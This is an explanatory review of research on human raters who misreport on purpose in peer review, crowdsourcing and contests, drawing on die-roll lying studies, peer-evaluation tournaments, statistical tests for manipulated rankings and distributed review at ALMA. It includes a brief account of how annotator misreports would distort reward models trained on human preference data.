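# Evidence that human raters misreport strategically in peer review and crowdsourcing

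## What strategic misreporting is and how researchers detect it

Strategic misreporting occurs when a rater knowingly reports a judgement they do not hold because doing so benefits them. It can occur in many settings where decisions depend on people's judgements. Journals and conferences ask scientists to judge one another's papers (peer review), teachers ask students to grade their classmates, firms ask managers to score their staff, and online platforms pay large numbers of strangers small sums to label pictures or text (crowdsourcing). Companies that build AI systems also pay people to say which of two model answers is better, and train the model on their choices.

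A report is sincere if it matches what the rater believes, even if the belief is wrong. For example, a reviewer who gives a brilliant paper a low score because they misunderstood it is being sincere. If a reviewer admires a rival's weak paper but gives it a low score, the report is insincere, even though the score is correct.

### Where the definition stops

Honest error is the most common alternative explanation for a strange rating. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) describes people rating the quality of reviews when their ratings had no effect on which papers a conference accepted, so they had no reason to be strategic. The ratings were still inconsistent and biased, and some people rated more harshly than others. Inconsistent ratings and disagreement should therefore be expected from sincere raters, and neither is evidence of strategy.

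Unconscious bias is harder to separate from strategic misreporting, because both follow the rater's interests. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five ambiguous accounting cases. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. The auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, and the others 21%. Because that gap could reflect either deliberate favour or biased judgement, a further experiment tried to tell the two apart. In it, 112 people worked in groups of four, made up of a company's buyer, its seller and an agent for each. The agents gave a public opinion of the company's value and then a private one that only the experimenters saw, with a $3 bonus if the private figure came within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation. Agents who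 had knowingly shaded the public figure therefore had good reason to be accurate in private. The private valuations were still biased, and Moore and colleagues concluded that the agents believed them. The bonus was small, though, and some agents may have wanted to stay consistent with their public figure. Still, raters can favour their own interests without knowingly misreporting.

Carelessness means answering without properly reading the question. Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan (2026), in *More than just noise*, gave 1,112 Turkish university students a questionnaire with one item that told them to choose "Neutral". This check flagged 126 of them, about 11%, as careless, which is close to the 8 to 12% that researchers usually find. The students were unpaid volunteers, so people can answer carelessly even when they aren't paid.

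*Detecting Careless Responding in Survey Data Using Stochastic Gradient Boosting* counts both intentional and unintentional inattention as careless, provided the person is not trying to create a particular impression, so carelessness in this sense overlaps with strategic misreporting. Someone whose mind wanders is only careless. But a paid worker who decides to click at random because it is quicker and pays the same is misreporting strategically, since they knowingly pass off random answers as judgements.

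Finally, some people answer without an opinion, often to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found an annotator (a person paid to label data or compare AI outputs) who rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Such a rater probably has no settled judgement to conceal.

### Three motives

The outcome motive is the wish to change the decision that the ratings are used to make. For example, a student whose teacher grades on a curve can gain by marking classmates down. *Tactical Refereeing and Signaling by Publishing* (Popov, 2025) extends a model of journal refereeing to this case and to office workers who give feedback on colleagues. Sabotage is rating a rival below one's sincere judgement, and self-promotion is rating one's own work above it, where the rules allow self-rating.

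A rater motivated by pay cares about earnings and may be indifferent to the decision. A worker paid a few cents per photograph might tag every one "no defect" without looking, and earn the same for less work. The misreport need not favour anybody. Under some payment rules, the worker may report a careful guess at what other workers will say.

The relationship motive is the wish to stay on good terms with the person being rated. A manager who thinks an employee had a poor year may still write "meets expectations" to avoid a quarrel with someone they see every day. Rating someone else above one's sincere judgement is called leniency. Fear of retaliation can raise a score just as kindness can, and the resulting scores look the same.

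A rater can also have more than one motive. A scientist who praises an ally's weak paper may both want to please the ally and expect a favourable review in return.

### The temptation in numbers

Suppose three authors enter a contest with works that deserve 8, 7 and 6 out of 10, and everyone can see what each entry deserves. Each author rates the other two entries, and the highest mean rating wins. The table shows how the mean ratings change as the authors become less honest.

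| Reports | Mean of the 8 | Mean of the 7 | Mean of the 6 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sincere | 8 | 7 | 6 | the 8 |
| Author of the 7 gives the 8 a zero | 4 | 7 | 6 | the 7 |
| Authors of the 8 and the 7 give each other zeros | 4 | 3.5 | 6 | the 6 |
| Everyone gives zeros | 0 | 0 | 0 | three-way tie |

One dishonest zero is enough to make the second-best entry win. If the two strongest authors give each other zeros, the worst entry wins. If all three authors give zeros, the ratings carry no information, and the organiser can do no better than pick a winner at random.

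A reviewer whose own entry scored 7 can push the best entry below it without giving an obviously low score. Any score below 6 brings the best entry's mean under 7, so a 5 is enough, and a 5 looks like ordinary disagreement.

An author's own mean comes entirely from the other two, so giving a low score never lowers it. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020) point out in *Catch Me if I Can* that giving everyone the lowest possible score is therefore the dominant strategy in a contest decided by mean ratings. For a rater who cares only about winning, it works at least as well as any other report, whatever the rivals do and however good the rater's own work is. Even the author with the 8, who would win if everyone rated honestly, has a reason to give zeros as insurance.

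Rankings make it harder to work out how to misreport to one's own advantage, because the rater has to place some entry first. Stelmakh and colleagues studied a small case with five reviewers, each ranking three entries, and found no single rule for reordering an honest ranking that beat honesty for every reviewer. The most advantageous misreport depended on where the reviewer's own entry stood.

An organiser could try to remove the incentive to misreport. In *On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2018) trace the problem at scientific conferences to the overlap between authors and reviewers. They call a procedure strategyproof if no reviewer can change the position of their own paper, or of any other paper in which they have a conflict of interest, by changing their report. The contest above is not strategyproof. A procedure that ignores every review and ranks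 papers arbitrarily is strategyproof but not useful. Xu and colleagues built a useful one by dividing papers and reviewers into groups so that reviewers do not affect the group containing their own work. They also proved that, under mild assumptions about who wrote what, no strategyproof procedure can always rank one paper above another when reviewers unanimously prefer it. Stelmakh and colleagues note that such safeguards can reduce accuracy when reviewers are honest, and many conferences do not use them. Whether they are worth using depends on how much misreporting there is.

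### Four ways to detect it

Because researchers can see what raters report but not what raters believe, they have to infer misreporting from patterns that sincere raters would be unlikely to produce.

One way to detect strategic misreporting is to have raters who stand to gain from the result and raters who don't judge the same items. If contestants score their rivals' work two points lower than outsiders do, sabotage is a plausible reason. But the two groups tend to differ in other ways too. Contestants may know the field better, or simply have different taste. Experimenters can deal with part of this problem by randomly assigning who has a stake in the result, as Moore and colleagues did with their auditors, though unconscious bias could still explain the difference. Comparing average scores would also miss a rater who marks strong rivals down and weak ones up, leaving the average unchanged.

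Researchers can also change the stakes or the rules and see how the ratings respond. The best-known example is *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016). According to *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair* in The Conversation, 144 people drew pictures, submitted them to exhibitions and rated three pictures by others in each round from 0 to 10. In one condition, every picture on display earned its author a fixed sum. In the other, successful authors shared the reward, so a rival's success reduced their own earnings. If ratings of direct competitors fall when the reward is shared, the incentive is the likely cause.

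But changing the stakes usually changes more than the temptation to lie. Competition in the game also made the pictures more varied and innovative, so reviewers in the two conditions were judging different kinds of work. The problem is worse outside a laboratory, where a university that changes its grading rules may also attract different students or teach them differently.

Researchers can instead check reports against an outside measure of quality. On crowdwork platforms this is often a gold question, a task with a known answer mixed in with the others. Pictures and research papers have no answer key, so researchers need a substitute. Balietti and colleagues had 620 outside evaluators rate the pictures independently, which combines this method with the comparison between raters with and without a stake in the outcome. An outside measure can show that worse work beat better work, but it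 can't show by itself whether raters lied or were mistaken, since both can produce the same errors. The measure may also capture something other than what the raters had to judge. And when a trustworthy measure is easy to get, there is usually little need to ask for ratings.

The remaining method is to check whether a rater's reports are linked to the rater's own entry. A sincere judge should rank two essays the same way whether their own essay is excellent or poor, while a strategic judge also has to consider which of the two is the closer competitor to their own. Stelmakh and colleagues built a statistical test for rankings on this idea. The test doesn't require an outside measure of quality, but it detects manipulation much better when an impartial ranking is available.

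A link between reviewers' rankings and their own entries can have an innocent cause. A landscape painter may sincerely prefer landscapes, in which case their rankings will depend on their own entry without any strategy. Stelmakh and colleagues therefore assume that works go to reviewers at random and that honest reviewers' errors are unrelated to their own work. Their test detects only successful manipulation, and only across a whole group, so it cannot identify a culprit. With ratings, the method also misses anyone who gives every rival a zero, because they do so regardless of their own entry.

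### Preference data and reward models

When an AI company collects comparisons of model outputs, the raters usually have no work of their own among the outputs. A rater sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Each record contains the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that raters make these judgements under instructions and time pressure, and that two reasonable raters may disagree, so preference data are not ground truth in the way that answers to mathematics problems are.

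The developer then trains a reward model to predict the annotators' choices by giving each response a numerical score. Further training adjusts the AI system so that its responses earn high scores. Developers also use other signals, such as automatic checks of whether a program runs, but Ghafouri and colleagues describe preference-based training as still central to safety, personalisation and evaluation.

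The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts, in the words of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), to "logistic regression on reward differences". The same text treats the formula as an approximation and does not suppose that human values really are numbers on a single scale.

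The formula has no term for an annotator's motive. Suppose sincere annotators would prefer A to B 88% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 2 between their scores. If one report in five, chosen at random, is the reverse of what the annotator thinks, A wins only about 73% of the comparisons and the gap falls to about 1. If instead one annotator in five clicks at random, A wins about 80% and the gap is about 1.4. In both cases the reward model still ranks A above B, but it underestimates how much better the annotators think A is. Misreports that all favour a particular kind of response would do more damage, because they could raise the scores of such responses wherever they appear.

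In theory, an annotator can also have a reason to misreport on purpose. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that pooling comparisons from people with different preferences produces a single score for everyone, which can create incentives for strategic reporting. An annotator who wants the finished model to suit their own taste, and expects to be outvoted, may gain by exaggerating that taste in their answers. This is the same outcome motive, but the outcome is the model's behaviour rather than the prize.

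## Laboratory experiments with reviewers who compete for the same prize

Contestants who cared only about winning would give every rival a zero, but most people also dislike lying. Economists have measured how strong that dislike is by asking people to roll dice. In a method that Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi introduced in 2013, each participant rolls a die in private, reports the number to the experimenter, and receives money in proportion to it. Someone who rolls a 2 and reports a 6 triples their pay, and nobody can prove that they lied. The experimenter can still detect lying in the group as a whole, because each number would make up about one-sixth of the reports if everyone were honest.

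Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, pooled 90 studies that used this method or a close variant, and concluded that people "lie surprisingly little". The studies covered 44,390 participants in 47 countries. A little over half were students, and the others included bankers, children and nuns. They converted every report to a scale from −1 (the report that pays least) to +1 (the report that pays most), on which honest participants would average 0. The actual average was 0.234. For a six-sided die, that means an average report of about 4.1, when honesty would give 3.5 and maximal lying 6. Participants gave up roughly three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

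The average doesn't show how many people lied. It would be about the same if 23% of participants always claimed the top outcome and everyone else told the truth, or if many people each exaggerated a little. The pattern of reports that Abeler and colleagues found suggests a mixture of the two. In almost every die-roll experiment, people reported a 5 more than one-sixth of the time, so some of them lied without claiming a 6. When the same people reported many coin flips in a row, fewer than one in 20 claimed the winning side every time.

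Across the studies, people lied about as much when the most they could gain was $50 as when it was a few cents. The experimenter supplied the money in most studies, but in almost a dozen it came from another participant, and Abeler and colleagues found very similar behaviour in those. That similarity matters for peer review, where a false score takes something from a rival.

To find out why people hold back from lying, Abeler and colleagues ran new experiments with more than 1,600 participants. In one, people drew from an urn and reported whether they had drawn the higher-paying outcome. When the share of high-paying draws rose from 10% to 60%, the share of people who falsely reported one rose by almost 30 percentage points. A high report looks less suspicious when high draws are common, so this result makes sense if people care about how they look. If they minded only the lie itself, the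 make-up of the urn shouldn't have mattered. In another experiment, a computer made the draw, so the researchers could check each report, and people over-reported less. Abeler and colleagues concluded that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest.

Rating a rival differs from reporting a die roll in two ways that could increase lying. First, the value of a drawing or a research paper is a matter of opinion, so a low score is easier to excuse than a false report of a number the participant knows for certain. Second, pay in the die-roll studies didn't depend on what other participants did, but a contestant's chance of winning does, so a contestant who expects rivals to cheat may cheat in self-defence.

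### Pictures competing for the same exhibition

In the Art Exhibition Game, people drew pictures and scored one another's. Participants chose an exhibition for each picture, much as scientists choose a journal. Reviewers and artists didn't know one another's identity. A reviewer who had chosen the same exhibition as the artist was competing directly with them.

Balietti writes in The Conversation that a consistent number of reviewers knew about this competition and purposely marked the competitor down. As a result, reviewers agreed with one another less. Balietti and colleagues also found more unfair reviews when successful artists had to share the reward than when each earned a fixed sum.

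General harshness is an unlikely explanation, because a harsh reviewer would mark down every picture, whichever exhibition it was meant for. Taste is also unlikely, because people who send their work to the same exhibition probably like similar pictures and should, if anything, rate one another more kindly. Unconscious bias is harder to exclude, because a reviewer may honestly notice more faults in a picture that threatens their earnings, as the auditors and agents in the experiments by Moore and colleagues seem to have done with company accounts.

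Competition also made the selection of pictures worse. Balietti and colleagues checked the reviewers' choices against 23,627 ratings from the outside evaluators. Exhibitions rejected more pictures under competition, which should have raised the average quality of those they displayed. It didn't, because they rejected more of the good pictures too. The reviewers' scores therefore seem to have become a poorer guide to quality. Reviewers may have misjudged some pictures honestly, since the pictures were more innovative under competition and probably harder to judge.

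*Incentives, competition, and inequality in markets for creative production* (Balietti and Riedl, 2021) uses a version of the game to test whether the way prizes are divided matters. People recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, played in groups of nine for 12 rounds. They moved sliders to turn a simple face into any image they liked, sent it to one of three exhibitions, and scored three images by other players.

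Players competed in both versions of this game. In the flat version, each exhibition accepted up to two images and paid 250 tokens for each. In the tiered version, the top exhibition accepted one image and paid 500 tokens, the middle one accepted two at 250 each, and the bottom one accepted four at 125 each. Balietti and Riedl called a review strategic if it gave a direct competitor in the same exhibition less than 0.5 out of 10.

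The researchers had expected more strategic reviews in the tiered version, but both versions had about the same overall level. Within the tiered version, strategic reviews were concentrated in the top exhibition, where the prize was largest and only one image could win it. Players also called the top exhibition by far the least fair, although its high rejection rate probably contributed to that judgment.

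The images sent to the top exhibition were no worse than the others, so poor quality doesn't explain the extra scores near zero. They were more abstract, though, and some reviewers may have sincerely hated them. The cut-off of 0.5 also leaves out milder sabotage, such as a 4 for a picture the reviewer thinks deserves an 8.

Dropouts further complicate the comparison. Balietti and Riedl analysed only the 171 players in groups that nobody had left. Half of the tiered sessions lost at least one player, compared with 15% of the flat ones, and the players who left tended to be those who had fallen behind in earnings. In the tiered groups that were analysed, therefore, even the least successful members had kept playing, and they may have reviewed differently from the players who gave up.

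### Envelopes and unusual uses for paper

In an earlier experiment, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010) paid participants to stuff envelopes and address them by hand. In one version, participants counted their rivals' envelopes and judged the handwriting, and these reports affected everyone's pay. According to *Peer Evaluation Tournaments* (Dufwenberg, Görlitz and Gravert, 2024), participants often underreported their rivals' output, but only slightly. Differences in taste can't explain a low count, and honest mistakes should produce high counts as well as low ones. The counts are therefore some of the clearest laboratory evidence of sabotage, though they suggest that most of it was mild.

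Beyond the misreporting itself, Carpenter and colleagues found that workers produced less because they expected their rivals to sabotage them. Output was generally higher in ordinary tournaments without peer evaluation.

Dufwenberg and colleagues then ran a tournament that gave players a strong incentive to misreport, because they scored themselves as well as their rivals. At a University of Gothenburg laboratory, 140 people were divided into groups of five. Each person had three minutes to list unusual uses for a piece of paper, such as making a hat or insulating a house. The winner of each group received 500 Swedish kronor, about $50, and the others received 50 kronor.

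Players learned the scoring rule only after the researchers had collected their answers, so the rule couldn't affect how hard they tried. Each player then received copies of all five answer sheets, including their own, and scored them from 0 to 10 for originality. The player with the highest total out of 50 won. The researchers announced only the winner's ID number and kept the individual scores secret.

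The best strategy for someone who wanted only the money was to give themselves 10 and everyone else 0. Eight of the 140 players (5.7%) did so. On average, players gave themselves 7.14 and their rivals 4.32. Most players passed up a large advantage. If four players gave these average scores and the fifth gave themselves 10 and everyone else 0, the fifth would finish with about 27 points and each rival with about 20.

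To see whether the best players won, Dufwenberg and colleagues scored each sheet independently of the players. The score was based on the number of valid answers, the number of categories they covered, and how rare each answer was among people who had done the same task in an earlier study. The table shows how often players of each rank won. If winning had been pure luck, every rank would have won 20% of the time.

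| Rank within the group | Share who won |
|---|---|
| Best | 38% |
| Second | 30% |
| Third | 19% |
| Fourth | 11% |
| Worst | 0% |

The scores still carried a good deal of information, and each step up the ranking raised the chance of winning by 9.5 percentage points. But the best player failed to win in most groups, even though a rule based only on the independent scores would have picked that player every time. Sincere disagreement about originality accounts for some of these failures, but the experiment doesn't show how many.

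Dufwenberg and colleagues interpret the gap between 7.14 and 4.32 as cheating. They reason that every sheet receives one score from its author and four from rivals, so the two averages would be equal if everyone reported the true quality. That is correct, but honest players can misjudge the true quality. A player who thinks their own ideas are unusually clever will sincerely give themselves a high score. They also know what they meant by a cryptic answer, while a rival sees only the words. Overconfidence of this kind could produce part or even most of the gap without anybody misreporting.

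A comparison group could have helped to separate strategic misreporting from overconfidence. The researchers could have asked some players to score the sheets with no prize at stake, and any remaining gap would then have come from overconfidence. They could also have compared the players' scores with those of disinterested raters using the same scale. They did ask 278 students to assess answers from the experiment, but only to check that the independent ranking was sensible.

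The eight players who gave themselves a 10 and the other four players zeros almost certainly misreported on purpose, since it is hard to believe that anyone sincerely saw no originality in four different lists and perfection in their own. The 5.7% is closer to a minimum for strategic misreporting than to an estimate of it, because an unknown number of others shaded their scores by a few points.

### A theory about looking like a cheat

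To explain why so few players took full advantage, Dufwenberg and colleagues use a theory that Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg published in 2018 to account for the die-roll results. In that theory, people dislike being suspected of cheating, and dislike it more the larger the suspected lie, but don't mind the cheating itself.

The version for tournaments begins with a measure of cheating. Suppose there are $N$ players, player $j$'s work has true quality $x_j$, and player $i$ gives it the score $y_{ij}$. The amount by which player $i$ cheats is

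$$c_i = \max\{y_{ii}-x_i,\,0\} + \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max\{x_j-y_{ij},\,0\}$$

The first term is the number of points that players add to their own score. The second is the average number they take from each rival. In a group of five, taking one point from each of the four rivals improves a player's position as much as adding one point to their own score, so the two terms have equal weight.

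A loser gets a payoff of 0. A winner gets

$$1-\theta\,\tilde{c}_i$$

where 1 is the value of the prize, $\tilde{c}_i$ is how much the other players think the winner cheated, and $\theta$ is how much people mind that. Only winners pay this cost, because the group learns nothing about the scores except who won.

If $\theta$ is zero, everyone gives themselves 10 and the others 0, so all the totals are equal and the winner is random. Dufwenberg and colleagues prove that if $\theta$ is above zero, there is an equilibrium (no player can do better by changing only their own strategy) where everyone sometimes cheats, everyone sometimes wins, and better players win more often.

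For example, suppose the best player in a group of five deserves a 5, a weaker player deserves a 4, and a total of 26 points is enough to compete for the prize. If rivals score honestly, the best player gets 20 points from them and needs to claim a 6, a one-point lie. The weaker player gets 16 points and needs to claim a 10, a six-point lie. In this equilibrium each player's cheating has to average $1/\theta$ points, or half a point if $\theta$ is 2. The best player can then tell the one-point lie half the time, but the weaker player can tell the six-point lie only one time in 12, so the weaker player competes and wins less often.

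The winning rates in Gothenburg fit this pattern fairly well. The theory implies that the worst player should win occasionally, and none did, but with only 28 groups that isn't strong evidence against it. If the worst player had a 5% chance of winning in each group, none would win in 28 groups about a quarter of the time.

The theory also predicts, more distinctively, that people cheat more when it is harder to tell whether they did. In half of the sessions, Dufwenberg and colleagues told players before the scoring that everyone would see the independent quality scores at the end. A weak player who won would then look suspicious. Two of the 70 players in these sessions gave one 10 and four zeros, compared with six of the 70 in the other sessions. The difference is in the predicted direction, but eight people are too few for a firm conclusion. The best player won in six of the 14 groups with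 the announcement and five of the 14 without it. Dufwenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment was too small to detect an effect of that size.

Explanations other than a concern for appearances would fit the results about as well. People who dislike lying would also shade their scores without going to the extreme, and a weak player would need to tell a bigger lie to win whether or not anyone was watching. The evidence that people care about appearances comes mainly from the urn and computer experiments, where Abeler and colleagues found that people also want to be honest for its own sake.

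The theory also assumes that, in the equilibrium above, the shame of winning exactly cancels the value of the prize, so players don't care whether they win. This simplifies the mathematics, but it is hard to believe of people who gave themselves a generous score in the hope of winning 500 kronor.

### What people do when told to manipulate

A reviewer who is willing to cheat also has to know how, and rankings are harder to exploit than ratings. Stelmakh and colleagues ran an experiment to see what strategies people find. They worried that students grading real homework would mostly be honest, leaving little manipulation to study, so they invented a game and told the players to manipulate it.

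The 55 participants were attending a graduate course on AI at Carnegie Mellon University. Each round of the game had 20 players, each with an imaginary submission that had a different value from 1 to 20. Players saw the values of their own submission and four others, then ranked those four. An honest player would rank them in order of value.

The game used the Borda count to combine the rankings, giving a submission one point for each first place, two for each second place, and so on. The submission with the lowest total won. Each submission appeared in four rankings, so one that came first, second, second and fourth would have a total of nine. Players couldn't rank their own submissions, so they could improve their position only by adding points to rivals' totals.

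Suppose a player's own submission is worth 10, and the four submissions the player must rank are worth 16, 12, 7 and 2. The table shows the honest ranking and several dishonest ones.

| Strategy | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 16 | 12 | 7 | 2 |
| Reverse the honest order | 2 | 7 | 12 | 16 |
| Put the closest rivals last | 2 | 16 | 7 | 12 |
| Put better submissions at the bottom | 2 | 7 | 16 | 12 |
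| Put worse submissions at the bottom | 12 | 16 | 7 | 2 |

Ranking the closest rivals last helps the player more than the obvious trick of reversing the order. Most of the effect of a reversal is wasted, because it adds three points to the total of the 16, which will probably finish ahead of the player anyway. It also takes a point off the total of the 7, which is close behind and could overtake. If the closest rivals are ranked last, the 12 receives four points instead of the two it would get in an honest ranking, which may be enough to drop it below the player's own submission. The 2 gains three places, but it is so far behind that this rarely matters.

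Stelmakh and colleagues calculated how much each strategy would help a single manipulator among honest players. Ranking the closest rivals last helped whatever the rank of the player's own submission. Reversing the order helped players with strong submissions and hurt those with weak ones, and the average gain was zero. Putting worse submissions at the bottom never did better than ranking honestly.

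In the first four rounds, the participants played against computer players that always ranked honestly. After each of these rounds they learned whether their strategy had helped, and after the second they also got a hint about the rules. In the fifth round they played against one another. The next table shows how their strategies changed. Its percentages leave out players whose strategy Stelmakh and colleagues couldn't classify (four to seven in the earlier rounds and 18 in the last).

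| Round | Opponents | Reversed the order | Put closest rivals last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Honest computer players | 50% | 37% |
| 2 | Honest computer players | 33% | 53% |
| 3 | Honest computer players | 5% | 93% |
| 4 | Honest computer players | 3% | 96% |
| 5 | Other participants | 6% | 78% |

Half of the manipulators began with a strategy that gained them nothing on average, but almost all of them had found a good one by the third round. In the last round, 16% went further and chose a ranking designed to beat opponents who put their closest rivals last.

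Real reviewers would probably learn more slowly, because they don't know exactly how good each submission is and no one tells them afterwards whether a dishonest ranking worked. A first-time manipulator at a conference or in a class is more like a player in round one than in round four. The experiment also doesn't show how many people would manipulate if nobody asked them to, because participants were instructed to manipulate, and 53 of the 55 tried to in every round.

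### Catching the manipulators

Stelmakh and colleagues collected these rankings to find out whether their statistical test could detect manipulation. For each reviewer, the test compares where the reviewer's own submission finished with where it would have finished on average if the reviewer had ranked the others at random. If it finished ninth and would have averaged tenth, the reviewer's ranking moved it up one place. The test adds up these differences for all the reviewers.

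An honest reviewer can gain a place by luck, so the test estimates how large a total gain would arise by chance. It shuffles the records of who wrote what, without making anyone the author of something they reviewed. An honest ranking doesn't depend on the reviewer's own submission, so if the reviewers are honest, the shuffled totals should be similar to the real one. The test reports manipulation if the real total is larger than about 95% of the shuffled totals. If its assumptions hold, it raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time.

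The organiser can also supply impartial rankings, for example from an instructor who has graded the same homework. The test then evaluates each reviewer as if all the others had ranked honestly. To measure how well both versions work, Stelmakh and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of 20 participants from each round and recorded how often the test detected strategic ranking.

| Round | Detected with impartial rankings | Detected without them |
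|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 17% |
| 2 | 57% | 2% |
| 3 | 87% | 16% |
| 4 | 100% | 1% |
| 5 | 9% | 8% |

With impartial rankings, the test became more reliable as the players became more skilful, because it detects manipulations that succeed. Without impartial rankings, it was nearly useless in these data, even though nearly everyone was cheating. The players had chosen their strategies to beat honest opponents, and those strategies often failed in a group of 20 manipulators, so there was no gain for the test to detect.

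The low figure for the fifth round seems to be bad luck, because the assignment of submissions to reviewers happened to leave few players able to improve their position. When Stelmakh and colleagues simulated 1,000 other assignments with the same mixture of strategies, the test with impartial rankings could detect manipulation in that round too. The test still worked when they added a fair amount of error to the impartial rankings.

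When an organiser has only the reviewers' own rankings, a negative result is therefore weak evidence that the reviewers ranked honestly. Stelmakh and colleagues suggest pooling data from several years of the same course, which would make the test without impartial rankings more sensitive.

### Small prizes, student volunteers and anonymity

The prizes in these experiments were small. Players in the study by Balietti and Riedl earned an average of $3.80, and the prize in Gothenburg was about $50, while a paper in a leading journal may get a researcher a permanent job. The die-roll studies suggest that stakes matter little, but they tested nothing above $50, so their results may not hold when a career is at stake. Near-zero scores were concentrated in the top exhibition, where the prize was twice as large as in the middle one, so larger prizes may lead to more misreporting. But the top exhibition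 also had only one winner, and the number of prizes may have mattered more than the money.

The objection that many participants were students is weaker than it first appears, at least for the evidence that people generally dislike lying. Almost half of the participants in the die-roll studies were not students, and people in every country studied took, on average, no more than about half of the possible gain from lying. Abeler and colleagues also cite several studies in which people who cheat in the die-roll game are more likely to cheat outside the laboratory. But students and online workers have no professional stake in their judgements. A scientist may feel a duty to review fairly that participants do not feel when rating a list of uses for paper, or may resent a rival more than a participant would resent a stranger in the laboratory.

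Anonymity could affect the results in either direction. Players in Gothenburg knew that their rivals would never see their scores, which makes lying easier than in an office where colleagues might find out. Journal reviewers are usually anonymous to authors too, but the editor knows who they are and can compare their reports with those of other reviewers. If people lie less when someone can check, as they did when a computer recorded the draw, this oversight should deter the most blatant sabotage, though milder sabotage would still look like ordinary disagreement.

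The laboratory also removes almost all motive to help friends or avoid retaliation, because participants didn't know whose work they were scoring and had no reason to expect to meet that person again. In a small scientific field, by contrast, reviewers can often guess who wrote a paper, and the author may review one of their papers the next year.

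## Evidence from real scientific peer review

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, which review full papers and accept only a fraction of them. The largest conferences need thousands of reviewers, many of whom have submitted papers of their own. Some observatories and research funders require every applicant to review other applicants, a system called distributed peer review. In both systems, reviewers have an outcome motive, because marking a rival down may help their own submission. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that even a few selfish reviewers can seriously damage scientific standards.

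### What a dishonest reviewer stands to gain

A reviewer at a large conference gains very little from sabotaging other papers. For the 2026 meeting of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews of the 13,763 papers that reached a decision, or about four reviews per reviewer. Suppose ICLR accepted a fixed number of papers and a reviewer got four better papers rejected. The reviewer's own paper would move up four places in a list of nearly 14,000, which would matter only if it had been within four places of acceptance. If the organisers instead accept every paper that is good enough, the reviewer gains nothing by getting a rival paper rejected.

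Reviewers have much more influence over whether the papers they review are accepted than over whether their own are. *Prior and Prejudice* (2020) cites figures from the 2012 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where papers with a mean score of 2.67 out of 4 were six times as likely to be accepted as papers with a mean of 2.33. With three reviewers, that gap is one point from one reviewer. Better papers also tend to get higher scores, so the extra point can't explain the whole difference. Sabotage is a poor way for reviewers to get their own papers accepted, but it could work for someone who wants to block a particular paper, such as one that would publish the same idea first.

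Reviewers have a stronger motive to misreport in smaller competitions. Someone who reviews five of the 140 proposals in a funding round can affect about 4% of the competing proposals, compared with 0.03% of submissions at ICLR.

In the survey behind *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), participants mentioned reviewers with conflicts of interest who deliberately sabotage papers. Authors rarely know who wrote a harsh review or why, so these comments are evidence that some researchers suspect sabotage, but not of how often it occurs.

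### Reviewers with and without a paper of their own

The most direct check would be to compare scores from reviewers who have a competing paper with scores from reviewers who don't. Lower scores from the competing reviewers would be consistent with sabotage, but they could also have innocent causes.

Unless a conference assigns papers at random, reviewers who submit papers and reviewers who don't may review papers of different quality. Those who submit may work in popular areas that attract more weak papers. They may also be stricter because they have just spent months trying to meet the same standard.

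A more convincing study would compare two reviewers of the same paper, one who had also submitted a paper and one who had not, across thousands of papers. Large conferences already have the records to do this. Even then, a difference in their scores could reflect unconscious bias rather than deliberate misreporting, as it may have among the auditors that Moore and colleagues studied.

Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, found 52 published experiments run inside working peer-review systems and describes this randomised evidence as sparse and fragmented.

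Uchida, of the University of Chicago, used field experiments to separate reviewers' beliefs about papers from the scores they gave. Reviewers scored papers with or without seeing who wrote them, and in one experiment they also predicted how the papers would do later. If those predictions can't explain the scores, something other than perceived quality must have influenced the scores. Uchida concludes that reviewers treated student authors differently partly because they held mistaken beliefs about quality, and partly because they had other aims, such as favouring authors whose acceptance benefits others. Raising a score to benefit others fits the outcome motive, even if the reviewer gains nothing. It is misreporting only if reviewers understood that the score should reflect quality alone.

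### When applicants review each other

The largest body of data on applicants who review their rivals comes from ALMA, a radio observatory in Chile. Teams request about seven times as much observing time as it can give. Until 2019, panels of experts ranked the proposals. In 2021, ALMA introduced distributed review, in which each team names one member to rank ten other proposals. It used this system for most proposals that year and for nearly all in 2022.

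*Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) compared distributed review with panel review using more than 20,000 proposals and 160,000 reviews. Under distributed review, two reviewers who ranked the same pair of proposals put them in the same order 56% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random rankings. Panel members agreed about as often before they met to discuss the proposals.

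Carpenter and Corvillón didn't test for sabotage, but their figures make it unlikely that a large share of applicants reversed their rankings. Suppose two honest reviewers agree 56.5% of the time, and a share $f$ of reviewers turn their honest ranking upside down. The rate of agreement becomes

$$0.5 + 0.065\,(1-2f)^2$$

If one reviewer in ten did this, agreement would fall to about 54%, which would stand out in so much data. If one in 50 did, agreement would be 56%, and nobody would notice. Milder manipulation, such as moving one strong rival down a few places, would be even harder to detect.

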